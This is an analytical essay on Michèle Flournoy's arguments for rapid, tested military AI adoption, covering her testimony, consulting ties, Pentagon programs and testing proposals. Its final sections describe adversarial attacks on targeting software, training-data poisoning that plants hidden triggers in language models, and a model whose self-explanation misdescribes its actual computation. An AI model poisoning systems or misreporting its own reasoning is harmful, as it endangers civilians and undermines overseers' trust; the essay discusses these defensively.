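# Michèle Flournoy's public writing on military AI and the future of warfare

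## Flournoy's career, business ties and testimony to Congress

Michèle Flournoy is an American defense-policy expert and former senior Pentagon official. She argues that the US military must adopt artificial intelligence quickly, because China is doing so, and must also make it safe enough for its own troops to trust. She has made this case to Congress in 2019 and 2020 testimony, in a 2020 report on testing military AI, and in essays for Foreign Affairs, including "AI Is Already at War" (2023). Over the same years she has helped run WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that advises technology companies on selling to the Pentagon. Because her arguments overlap with her business, critics have asked how far they serve it.

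Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top civilian job in strategy and planning, from 2009 to 2012. She also co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and later became its chief executive. According to Jonathan Guyer's 2020 investigation for The American Prospect, the consultancy WestExec began with two younger Obama officials, Sergio Aguirre and Nitin Chadda, who wanted to start a firm after the 2016 election but lacked a well-known partner. Flournoy agreed to join if they found another prominent figure. They recruited Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, and the firm opened in 2017. In late 2020 Flournoy was a leading candidate for defense secretary, but President-elect Biden chose Lloyd Austin, a retired general.

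### From prototype to program of record

The Pentagon pays for new technology in stages, and different officials control each stage. Scouting offices run contests and pay companies to build prototypes, but they seldom have money for production. These offices include the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, and SOFWERX, which does similar work for Special Operations Command. To sell in quantity, a company needs a military service to decide that it wants the product, define what the product must do, request money in a future budget and hold a competition for the production contract. A product that completes these steps becomes a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, and its maker can count on steady revenue.

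The military services draft their budgets long before the money arrives. An officer who likes a prototype in 2019 may be unable to buy it until 2021, and a small company can run out of cash in between. Flournoy calls this gap the "valley of death", and much of her testimony concerns how to help companies survive it.

### Why she thought time was short

Flournoy testified on 29 October 2019 to the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group within the House Armed Services Committee. On 15 January 2020 she testified to the full committee about China. Her two written statements share many passages.

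Flournoy (2019) began *Recharging the National Security Innovation Base to Meet Emerging Threats* with Chinese military doctrine, which she wrote now holds that the side that makes and carries out battlefield decisions faster will gain the advantage, preferably by acting before its opponent has finished deciding. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on technologies that included AI. Its policy of "civil-military fusion" also required companies and laboratories to share any advance of military use with the armed forces.

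The second part of that theory was "system destruction warfare", a plan to cripple US networks at the start of a war with jamming, cyberattacks and strikes on satellites. Those networks carry orders, navigation signals and target locations. The two ideas reinforce each other, because a force that has lost its networks will make decisions slowly no matter what software it has. Flournoy therefore concluded that the United States needed tougher networks and more dispersed forces as well as better AI.

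Her third reason was the risk that Chinese leaders might misjudge whether the United States was able or willing to respond. She doubted that either government would start a war deliberately, given the costs. In *DOD's Role in the Competition with China*, Flournoy (2020) judged the risk of such a mistake greatest over the next ten years. The United States had announced the force it meant to build but had not yet bought it. The ten-year period runs to about 2030, so it is too early to judge her forecast.

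Flournoy told the task force that deterrence over the next five to ten years would depend largely on "cobbling together current capabilities in new ways". She asked, for instance, what it would take to threaten credibly to sink 300 military and merchant vessels within 72 hours, and suggested fitting existing bombers with long-range anti-ship missiles. New technology mattered more for the decade after that. The ten-year danger therefore supports faster AI adoption only indirectly. The case for hurrying rests mostly on lead times, because the Pentagon has to start buying early to have the systems later.

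Adam Smith, the committee's chairman, opened the January hearing by saying that a war with China was unlikely. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Role in Competing with China* (2020), he worried that preparing for one could draw money and attention away from alliances, intellectual property and other threats. Flournoy partly agreed. She expected China and Russia to rely in the near term on "grey zone" pressure, meaning coercion short of armed conflict, and she listed research, education and immigration policy ahead of weapons as ways to compete.

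She was also careful not to overstate China's strength. When a member asked her in October to rate the Chinese and Russian militaries against the American one, she said that neither compared overall. But she was concerned that China had invested in the weapons that could keep US forces from reaching the region or operating there. Jim Talent, a former senator who testified beside her, added that the Chinese government itself doubted whether its forces could carry out a complex mission. Doctrine is therefore good evidence of what Chinese planners want to do, but weaker evidence that they can do it.

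### Bridge funding and the quadcopter company

Flournoy made six recommendations in October and seven in January, when she added a call for the Pentagon to help set norms for new technology. Her most concrete recommendation was bridge funding, which the services could award competitively to sustain a proven prototype until a production contract was available.

In her written statements, Flournoy gives a hypothetical example: an AI company wins a SOFWERX contest in fiscal 2019, the Army plans to buy its product in the fiscal 2021 budget, and the company has to get through fiscal 2020. At the October hearing, she gave a real example. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Theories of Victory* (2020), she describes an unnamed "AI-enabled quadcopter company", a maker of small four-rotor drones, that had won the prototype contests it entered. It needed $10 to $20 million to survive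 until 2021, and no category of Pentagon money could cover the gap.

The gap arises from the fiscal calendar. Fiscal 2019 ended on 30 September 2019, and fiscal 2021 began on 1 October 2020. A company that won its last contest at the end of fiscal 2019 would wait at least 12 months for production money, and one that won in the spring of 2019 would wait about 18. Over 12 months, $10 to $20 million comes to $0.8 million to $1.7 million a month for salaries, parts and further development. Investors could pay that, but Flournoy said most were advising companies to stay out of the defense market because the returns were too uncertain.

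For a single company, the sum is trivial beside a defense budget of more than $700 billion, but the number of companies makes it difficult to fund them all. In her Foreign Affairs essay "America's Military Risks Losing Its Edge", Flournoy (2021) cited an Air Force official's estimate that one scouting office had brought in 2,300 companies over three years. Giving each of them $10 million would cost $23 billion. A bridge fund therefore has to turn most applicants away, and its value depends on how well officials choose.

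In the same answer to the task force, Flournoy described another AI company whose customer loved the product but canceled it because the military service lacked the cloud computing and data systems to run it. A bridge fund would only have delayed the cancellation. Representative Paul Mitchell was skeptical of a fund that would "just send money" and asked about investing alongside venture capital instead. Flournoy replied that a market would do more than either, because a Pentagon commitment to spend $10 billion on AI over five years would influence investors far more than a $10 million stake in one company.

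She developed that point in July 2020 with Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at WestExec, in CNAS's *Sharpening the U.S. Military's Edge*, a policy brief for whoever won that year's presidential election. They argued that the Pentagon had plenty of innovation but adopted too little of it. Scouting offices earn credit for finding new companies, while the officials who run production programs earn it for keeping costs and schedules stable, so those officials see risks where the scouts see opportunities. Flournoy and Chefitz listed the lack of bridge money last among the causes of the valley of death. "Perhaps most important", they wrote, was the absence of "big bets", large commitments in a few areas that would make the services want the new products. The 2021 essay presented the same program to a wider readership and warned that the US military could lose its edge within a decade.

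### Fewer ships, new units

Flournoy proposed to fund big bets partly with money taken from older types of equipment. She said the Pentagon should ask where the "knee in the curve" lies for every major program, meaning the point at which buying one more ship, aircraft or tank adds less than spending the same money to improve those already in service. In her example, the price of one more aircraft carrier might instead buy better defenses, drones for surveillance and refueling, and longer-range weapons for the rest of the fleet.

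She gave no figures, but a simple example illustrates her reasoning. If the Navy has eleven carriers, a twelfth adds about 9 percent to the fleet. If the same money would make each of the eleven more than 9 percent more effective, the upgrade is the better purchase. However, better ships can't always replace additional ones, because a carrier can be in only one ocean at a time. Talent told the same hearing that numbers "will continue to matter".

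In October, three members asked Flournoy which programs she would cut, and she gave none of them a list. She praised the head of the Marine Corps for being open about such trade-offs, and told Representative Michael Waltz in a written reply that the services first had to decide how they would fight. That order is reasonable, but it left the hardest part undone. Choosing what to cut is hard because, as she told the task force, every older program has "a defined and powerful constituency" that its replacement lacks.

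Her last major proposal was to create units that would put human-machine teaming into practice. The defense secretary could order the Marine Corps to field a task force of people working with AI and unmanned systems by the end of the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, and set similar goals for a carrier air wing, an Army brigade and a fighter squadron. A deadline would force each service to buy the equipment and learn to use it.

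In Flournoy's account, Congress was an obstacle because some members would not fund experimental systems until a service explained how it would use them, which the service could not do without first experimenting with them. She and Chefitz cited the 2020 budget, in which lawmakers initially refused to fund one of two large unmanned ships that the Navy wanted for trials, then restored the money. Requiring a plan before funding a full fleet is sensible, but it makes less sense for two ships meant to help the Navy write that plan.

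### WestExec, its clients and the conflict of interest

In a May 2018 interview for The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* (2018), Flournoy said that WestExec helped technology companies "figure out how to sell in the public sector space", including to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Bridge funding would help those same companies. The records of both hearings list her as WestExec's co-founder and managing partner, and in October she mentioned her "current capacity in consulting". Lawmakers therefore knew about the firm but not its clients, whose names it kept confidential.

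In 2020 Guyer confirmed that WestExec worked for Windward, an Israeli company that uses AI to track ships. He reported that another client, which he did not name, made drones that could scan a building's interior almost instantly. That November, people familiar with the firm's business told reporters that Shield AI, a San Diego drone company, was also a client. A Shield AI official said WestExec had played no role in winning the company's government contracts. In 2023 Flournoy disclosed advisory roles at Shield AI, which makes an AI-enabled quadcopter, and at Rhombus Power, another AI company.

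None of this establishes that Shield AI was the company Flournoy described in 2019, since other firms made similar drones. She said "we have an AI-enabled quadcopter company", but she was recounting what people in Silicon Valley were saying at the time, so "we" may not have meant WestExec.

Her other business ties were easier to document. Guyer found that Boston Consulting Group, where she was a senior adviser, had $1.6 million in defense contracts in 2013 and $32 million in 2016. Guyer also found that defense contractors gave CNAS at least $3.8 million while she was its chief executive. She joined the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large federal contractor, in October 2018, so she was a director at the time of both hearings. She received $192,474 for that role in 2019.

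William Hartung, an arms-control expert at the Center for International Policy, told The Intercept in 2018 that former officials with financial interests can distort policy when they use their contacts to press for it. When Flournoy was mentioned as a possible defense secretary, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, demanded in *We Need Answers on Michèle Flournoy’s Clients* that, before any Senate confirmation, she identify her WestExec clients and describe the programs she had worked on. Austin was nominated instead, so she never faced those questions in a confirmation hearing.

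When Guyer asked Flournoy about her opposition to a complete ban on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, she said that she takes positions because she thinks they serve US interests and that "the views I express are solely my own". She said WestExec was careful about which defense work it accepted. The firm said it did not lobby, and a staff member said it told clients whom to talk to but did not make the introduction. The firm attributed its secrecy to nondisclosure agreements that many clients required.

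The criticism applies more to some parts of her testimony than to others. Anyone can check the budget calendar, and Talent, who co-chaired a separate task force on defense innovation, supported bridge funding at the same hearing. Her knee-in-the-curve proposal would take orders away from the largest defense contractors, and a WestExec staff member told Guyer that one of them was also a client, so her advice did not suit everyone who paid the firm. The criticism applies more strongly to the quadcopter story, her most vivid evidence, because without the company's name lawmakers could not check the figures or ask whether she had a stake in the outcome.

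Concern about WestExec continued after her candidacy ended. The Intercept (2021) reported that more than 15 of the firm's consultants had joined the Biden administration by July 2021. WestExec did not reply to the outlet's detailed list of questions. A White House spokesperson said these officials brought a range of skills to government, including private-sector experience. Chefitz was among them and became special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy. Flournoy had once served as under secretary.

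## The argument of "AI Is Already at War" for faster adoption

Flournoy was still at WestExec when she published *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy 2023), her fullest argument for military AI, on 24 October 2023. The essay concentrated on AI, whereas her earlier testimony had covered defense innovation in general. She also submitted the essay to the Senate as her written statement.

Flournoy notes that the US military already uses AI, in work ranging from budgeting to raids. She argues that nobody could halt American progress, because the mathematics is public, the skills are widespread, and both curiosity and profit drive the research. She also thinks trying to halt it would be a mistake, because China is working to overtake the United States and, if it succeeded, its forces might act too fast for US forces to match. The first military to build AI into its operations at scale would gain a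 lead that keeps growing. She concludes that the Pentagon has to speed up its adoption of "responsible AI", its name for AI that is lawful, tested, traceable and possible to switch off.

"AI Is Already at War" depends mostly on the claim that a lead in military AI grows over time. Even if nobody can halt AI research, the Pentagon could still wait, watch other militaries make mistakes and buy a better product two years later, which would be dangerous only if latecomers couldn't catch up.

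### From maintenance forecasts to a model of Xi Jinping

Flournoy opens with a special operations team practicing a raid. A soldier tosses a small drone through a window, and the drone flies itself from room to room, sending video to the commander's tablet. Within minutes the team knows which rooms are empty, where family members are sleeping and where the target is. The drone came from Shield AI, one of the companies she had advised.

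Her other current examples are mostly office work. Air Force planners use AI to see how another squadron of F-35 fighters would affect costs, personnel, and bases. Maintenance software analyzes sensor data from ships and aircraft to forecast what servicing each will need and when. Analysts who once watched thousands of hours of video can use a model to pick out tanks or mobile missiles in minutes. She also credits AI with helping analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, but doesn't say how much it contributed.

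Image analysis has since moved much closer to combat. The Pentagon's main platform for it is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources in one display. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an intelligence official who said the system's image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, raised it to 5,000.

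Flournoy thought that such tools might give commanders a "perhaps even decisive" advantage. The 2026 war with Iran tested that idea against a much weaker opponent. US Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026), and it carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Yet the United States had still not achieved its objectives by June, when Scharre of CNAS reviewed the war in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Flournoy was right that AI would speed up targeting, but the war gives little support to the idea that faster targeting is decisive.

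Flournoy's main example of future fighting is a war over Taiwan. China would fight near home and could mass its forces easily, while US units would arrive from far away in smaller numbers. She wanted to offset some of that advantage with large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. A fighter pilot might send a swarm of drones to confuse enemy radar, or a submarine commander might use undersea drones to hunt for mines. Steckler found that swarming was still immature in 2026 and that every unmanned system in Ukraine needed at least one human pilot. Many cheap drones also can't fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific.

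Flournoy proposes a language model that imitates Xi Jinping. Intelligence agencies would train it on all the available writings and speeches of Chinese leaders, along with US intelligence reports about them. Analysts could ask the model when Xi would use force against Taiwan, or have it play out a crisis. She says the model must cite the sources behind its key judgments and must not be prone to "hallucinations", or made-up answers.

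Avoiding made-up answers is difficult even for facts anyone can check. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. But a model could meet both conditions and still be wrong about Xi. Leaders choose their public words for an audience, and analysts have few past crises to test the model's answers against. Using the model to find possibilities that analysts had missed would be safer than using it to forecast.

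### Does the first adopter keep its lead?

Flournoy compares military AI to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. She writes that the first military to master AI will "reap exponential advances". She expects that military to make faster decisions with better information, keep its networks running under attack and control swarms of drones. Those are real benefits, but they don't explain why its lead would grow. Moore's law didn't favor one user over another, since everyone who bought chips got the faster ones.

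If the military value of AI doubles every two years for two rivals, a leader with a three-month head start stays about 9 percent ahead, and one with an 18-month head start stays about 68 percent ahead. The percentage grows only if being ahead itself makes a military improve faster, perhaps because its systems learn from combat data that rivals lack. That may happen, but Flournoy doesn't make the case for it.

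Scharre thinks the actual gap is small. He cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading ones by three months. Chinese companies keep up partly by training their models on the output of American ones. He suggests that Washington might stretch the lead to 18 months by blocking that copying and keeping advanced chips out of China. Even then, he expects only "a small lead in what will be a constant race".

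However, Flournoy's claim is about the first military to adopt AI, not the first country to invent it. Although a rival can copy a model in months, it can't acquire another military's training and habits the same way. Scharre agrees that adoption matters more than invention, but his historical examples also show that early adopters can lose their lead. Britain was the first to innovate with aircraft carriers, then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it had put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation.

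Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how broadly a military uses a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. Steckler reaches a similar view, drawing on the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, who holds that adoption depends on organizational change as well as money. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon. On that view, a military does not acquire AI on a single date. Steckler illustrates the gap between having a technology and using it with the example of a US warship captain who, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

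Steckler's evidence supports Flournoy on urgency. A military needs years to rewrite doctrine, train operators and build supply chains, and he warns that a major war may not last that long. So the case for starting early is stronger than the case for a lasting lead. The Washington Times (2026) reported that executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, had nonetheless urged the United States to use its "first-mover advantage". They conceded that language models were mainly helping junior staff to summarize emails and draft memos.

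### A halt and the 2026 calls for pacing

When Flournoy wrote, the best-known call for a pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Flournoy didn't name the letter, and she answered a broader proposal, "stopping American AI progress". The mathematics is public and the skills are widespread, which does make that impossible. But these facts matter less for the most powerful models, which require so many chips that only a few companies can afford to train them.

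In 2026 the leaders of several of those companies themselves asked for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

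Flournoy was arguing against stopping development, but pacing of this kind would delay particular steps while development continued. Amodei's plan is also about how companies build new models, so it would not limit how fast the Pentagon adopts existing ones.

Her worry about China still applies, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is close to the whole three-month lead that Epoch AI estimated, and Chinese laboratories might use the time to catch up. But companies that copy American models would also have to wait longer for new ones. A three-month delay also matters little to a military that takes years to retrain its forces.

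### The reforms and what became of them

Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to build shared cloud services, data standards, testing tools and computing power so that each AI project would not have to start from nothing. She proposed a digital corps modeled on the Army Medical Corps and a part-time reserve for technology workers to staff those projects. She also proposed a new academy that would offer a free college education in return for at least five years of government service.

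She also wanted easier visas for technologists. In the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, the government selected 110,791 of 758,994 eligible registrations, or less than 15 percent. Several employers could register the same person, so an individual's chances were higher. Because noncitizens can rarely work on classified projects, easier visas would help the Pentagon mainly through its suppliers.

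Flournoy proposed a separate career path for Pentagon staff who buy commercial technology, with promotions for delivering it quickly. Most Pentagon buyers were trained to buy submarines, missiles and jets, which involves holding a contractor to fixed specifications for years. Buyers on the new path would instead describe a problem and let companies compete to solve it. She also asked Congress to let the Pentagon move money from failing AI projects to promising ones, and to give the CDAO bridge funding for projects in the "valley of death" between prototype and production.

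In its 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told every service to use special hiring and pay powers for AI jobs, and the Army has created new career paths in AI and robotics. But Steckler reports that the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 and that graduates of an Army AI program have fared worse in promotions than the Army as a whole. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ended Pentagon-funded study at many of the country's top technical schools.

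The evidence for early production money is better. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, through a program meant to get new technology into the field quickly. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract was worth a little more than Flournoy's quadcopter company had needed in 2019. But LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, so its success is better evidence for buying a simple, proven design than for buying AI.

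### Replicator

Flournoy mentioned Replicator, a program that was meant to supply the kind of drones she wanted for Taiwan. The Pentagon had announced it in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had a deadline and support from senior leaders, much like the big bets she had recommended in 2020. Five days before her essay appeared, the analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress that the Pentagon could rarely buy so quickly under its normal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

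The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline, and the exact number was secret (Washington Times, 2025). T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator-1, defended the project by saying that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands on contract (Maher, 2025). That is progress, but the goal was to have the drones in service.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The Pentagon asked to shift $300 million to Replicator in 2023 and secured another $200 million for 2024. Most of the drones Replicator delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, so $500 million would have bought about 5,000 of them.

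Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The project had no budget line of its own, and the services that supplied the money insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the military branches chose the drones, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. The specialist buyers and flexible funding that Flournoy proposes might have helped with both problems.

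Her reforms could not have fixed other problems. American factories couldn't produce enough drones. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon selected some systems before they were finished and struggled to buy software that could command many different drones at once. Steckler adds that units received no new doctrine for using the drones. Replicator's deadline mostly led to purchases, without the learning Flournoy had expected to come with them.

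The Pentagon has since moved Replicator to a new group within Special Operations Command. Scharre reports that it has also committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027. That comes to about $3,000 each, which suggests much simpler machines than the Switchblade.

### The CDAO and the AI Acceleration Strategy

Flournoy had wanted a stronger CDAO. In August 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office, which had reported directly to him, under the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led one of the CDAO's predecessors, told Breaking Defense that it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority" (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*,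 2025). A defense official replied that the new arrangement would carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield".

The Defense Innovation Unit's history supported Shanahan's position. It had also once reported to the research chief, and senior officials reportedly felt this had weakened it. Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the defense secretary.

Although the CDAO had lost rank, its workload grew. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a Pentagon memo, the AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026). He let the CDAO release military data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and gave any office that refused the CDAO's requests seven days to explain why. He also wanted the newest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms and AI agents for battle planning, were to hold their first demonstrations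 within six months.

Much of this matches what Flournoy had asked for, including shared data, more computing power and more flexible funding. But she thought the risks of slowing down and of racing ahead without precautions were both unacceptably high, while Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that can waive rules not set by law, including those on testing.

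Scharre welcomed the strategy's attack on red tape but thought speed alone would not be enough. More than a million people had used the Pentagon's new AI models, about a third of those with access. He wanted officials to measure how often people used the models and whether those people's work improved. He also blamed Pentagon leaders for a contract dispute with Anthropic that turned many AI engineers against military work. Flournoy had counted on closer ties with technology companies because she thought the Pentagon could never hire as many experts as the companies do.

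Kane and Chaudhry agreed that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they argued that the Pentagon had not built the staff, training and infrastructure to replace them, so only a few keen offices would adopt AI. They also reported that the pace-setting projects missed their July deadline and that the Pentagon had said nothing about their status. The projects may not have failed, but without that information outsiders can't judge the strategy by the test that Hegseth set.

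Maven is the clearest case of a tool making it through the Pentagon's system. In 2026, nine years after development began, Pentagon leaders ordered that it become a program of record. The CDAO, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that existing programs would continue. Staffing is harder to assess. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's office for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. By late November, the renamed office's website listed only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

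## Her proposals for testing military AI

Flournoy's case for speed depends on testing, because she thinks troops won't use AI they don't trust. She made this argument at length in *Building Trust through Testing*, a report WestExec published on 5 October 2020. She wrote it with Chefitz and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA who became director of national intelligence the following January.

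The three presented the report a day later at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Flournoy said the Pentagon's established testing system did not suit AI. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, the report attributed the difficulty to brittle software, limited data and the complexity of fitting AI into larger systems.

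### Why tests made for hardware fall short

Hardware tests rely on a finished design that behaves predictably. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, then tell pilots to stay well below that load. Other wings of the same design will behave much the same way, and a wing that survives a heavy load will also survive a lighter one.

Machine learning offers no such assurance, because developers don't write the rules an image-recognition tool uses to tell a tank from a truck. They feed it thousands of labeled pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the tool gives the right labels. If most of the tanks in those pictures stood in a desert, the tool may have learned to identify them by the sand. In that case it will pass every desert test and fail in a forest, a weakness engineers call brittleness.

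Limited data makes this kind of failure hard to find. A military may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest missile launcher, and fewer still of one under camouflage. Developers want those pictures for training, but testers need ones the tool has never seen.

Updates also make testing harder. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats training data as no less important than code, so testers have to track versions of both and test again when either changes. It also cites research in which improving one model can make the larger system worse. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expected weapons to combine older equipment with both "bolted on" and "baked-in" AI. Their *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warned that testers must also look for errors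 that spread from one AI system to another.

Even a simple claim about accuracy takes a lot of testing. Suppose commanders want 95 percent confidence that a targeting tool mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of making no mistakes in *n* trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 varied examples without an error, and might have to repeat the work after an update. The result would hold only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

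An enemy will look for conditions that the testers missed. "The adversary gets a vote", Flournoy told the CSET audience, and in 2023 she gave the example of an enemy who tricks an image-recognition tool into targeting a civilian vehicle instead of a military one. An attacker could do this in at least two ways. Such a tool typically scores an object against each category and reports the highest score, so an attacker with access to a similar tool might find markings that raise the "military" score but mean nothing to a person. An attacker with access to the training data might instead add pictures of a common civilian truck, labeled as a missile carrier. Ordinary tests would miss the problem unless they included those markings or that truck. The resulting strike would kill civilians and, as Flournoy wrote, damage American credibility and moral authority. Her remedy was red-teaming, in which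 friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

### What the 2020 report recommended

Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz wanted one body to coordinate AI testing across the Pentagon. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, which reproduces a FedScoop article, describes a team that would draw its members from the services and the civilian offices and report to the deputy defense secretary's office. The team would mostly research testing methods but would also assess particular models. Flournoy and her co-authors wanted the Pentagon to share that research with companies and universities.

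Flournoy and her co-authors also proposed matching the amount of testing to the risk. Flournoy said no single approach would suit every system. A wrong maintenance forecast may ground an aircraft for a day, while a targeting error can kill a family, so it makes sense to assign more testers and time to the targeting tool.

This is harder with general-purpose models, because their uses change. A language model that summarizes emails in one office can help rank targets in another, as Claude did during the war with Iran. Flournoy later warned that the danger was greatest when the military moved AI from one situation to another without enough testing. Officials would therefore have to assign a risk level to each use of a model, and assign a new one when its use changed.

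Simulation could make some of this testing cheaper. Chefitz recommended it, along with the standards that private industry applies to safety-critical systems. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that autonomous systems can be dangerous to test even on a military range, so engineers have to decide in advance which failsafes to build in. A simulation helps only if it resembles the real environment, such as a forest, closely enough to expose the mistakes a system would make there.

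The report also recommended that Congress give the Pentagon new budget powers to buy testing tools and studies from private companies. These purchases would have created business for the kind of technology company that WestExec advised. The more thorough testing it called for, however, would have raised costs for any client that sold AI to the military.

### Trust and the first serious failure

CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing* argues that better testing would increase trust in AI systems and so speed up their deployment. Flournoy described the alternative in her 2023 essay: the first time AI contributed to a disaster on the battlefield, troops would be unlikely to trust it again, and lawmakers would probably suspend or ban its use. A single failure could then lead the military to give up or delay other useful tools.

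Self-driving cars offer some evidence, and Chefitz had told the CSET audience to learn from their accidents. On 24 October 2023, the day Flournoy's essay appeared, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to expand. One bad accident helped to ruin a company, which fits Flournoy's argument, but regulators did not turn against the whole technology.

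The Pentagon has also sometimes adopted AI before testing it thoroughly. By 2026 its new AI models were in wide use, but much of its responsible AI program was unfinished. Many people used the models to draft and summarize text, and could check the results themselves. Flournoy's argument applies better to combat. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis, for example, had no chance to check the results that way.

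Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CSET event that people in the department feared testing would become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the concern and said that the United States could lose its technical advantage if the Pentagon didn't balance thorough testing with speed. She proposed lighter checks for low-risk tools and better coordination. Haines asked whether the Pentagon could meet high standards "in a way that actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it".

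That answer leaves the trade-off in place. Three more months of testing may prevent a wrongful strike, but they may leave a ship without software that would have warned the crew of a missile. The trust argument favors the longer test when a single failure could turn troops or Congress against AI in general. It gives little reason to delay maintenance software, whose failures rarely make the news.

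### Must anyone "fully understand" a model?

In 2023 Flournoy added several demands to those of the 2020 report. She wanted the Pentagon to ensure that the behavior of every AI model it adopts is "explainable", which she defined as "fully understood by its users and developers". She worried that planners might make dangerous decisions on the advice of a "black box", a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. She also called for more work on explainable AI at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and more spending on AI safety research.

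No large language model meets that standard. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps one of the company's models took to produce its answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked the model to add 36 and 59, it computed a rough total and the exact last digit separately, then combined them. When they asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the standard method of carrying the one. A commander who asks such a model to justify a recommendation may likewise get a plausible account that doesn't match what the model did.

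If the Pentagon enforced Flournoy's definition, it would have to give up its current language models and probably most modern image recognition. She can't have intended that, since she proposed building a language model of Xi Jinping in the same essay. She also said the Pentagon could achieve explainability by strengthening its tests, but tests mainly show how a model behaves, not why it behaves that way.

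A weaker standard would require users to know where a model works, where it fails and how to switch it off. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors used general anesthetics safely for generations without fully knowing how they work. They could rely on trials because the next patient usually resembled the earlier ones. A military can't rely on tests in the same way, because its opponent will try to create situations that the testers never saw. Partial explanations of how a model works are therefore useful, especially when they show that it relies on something an enemy could fake.

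Flournoy also wanted AI vendors to tell the Pentagon where all their training data came from. This would help testers look for planted data, but it would not be enough. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. Even so, no vendor can check every page in a training set drawn from much of the internet, so the Pentagon would still need to test the finished model by attacking it.

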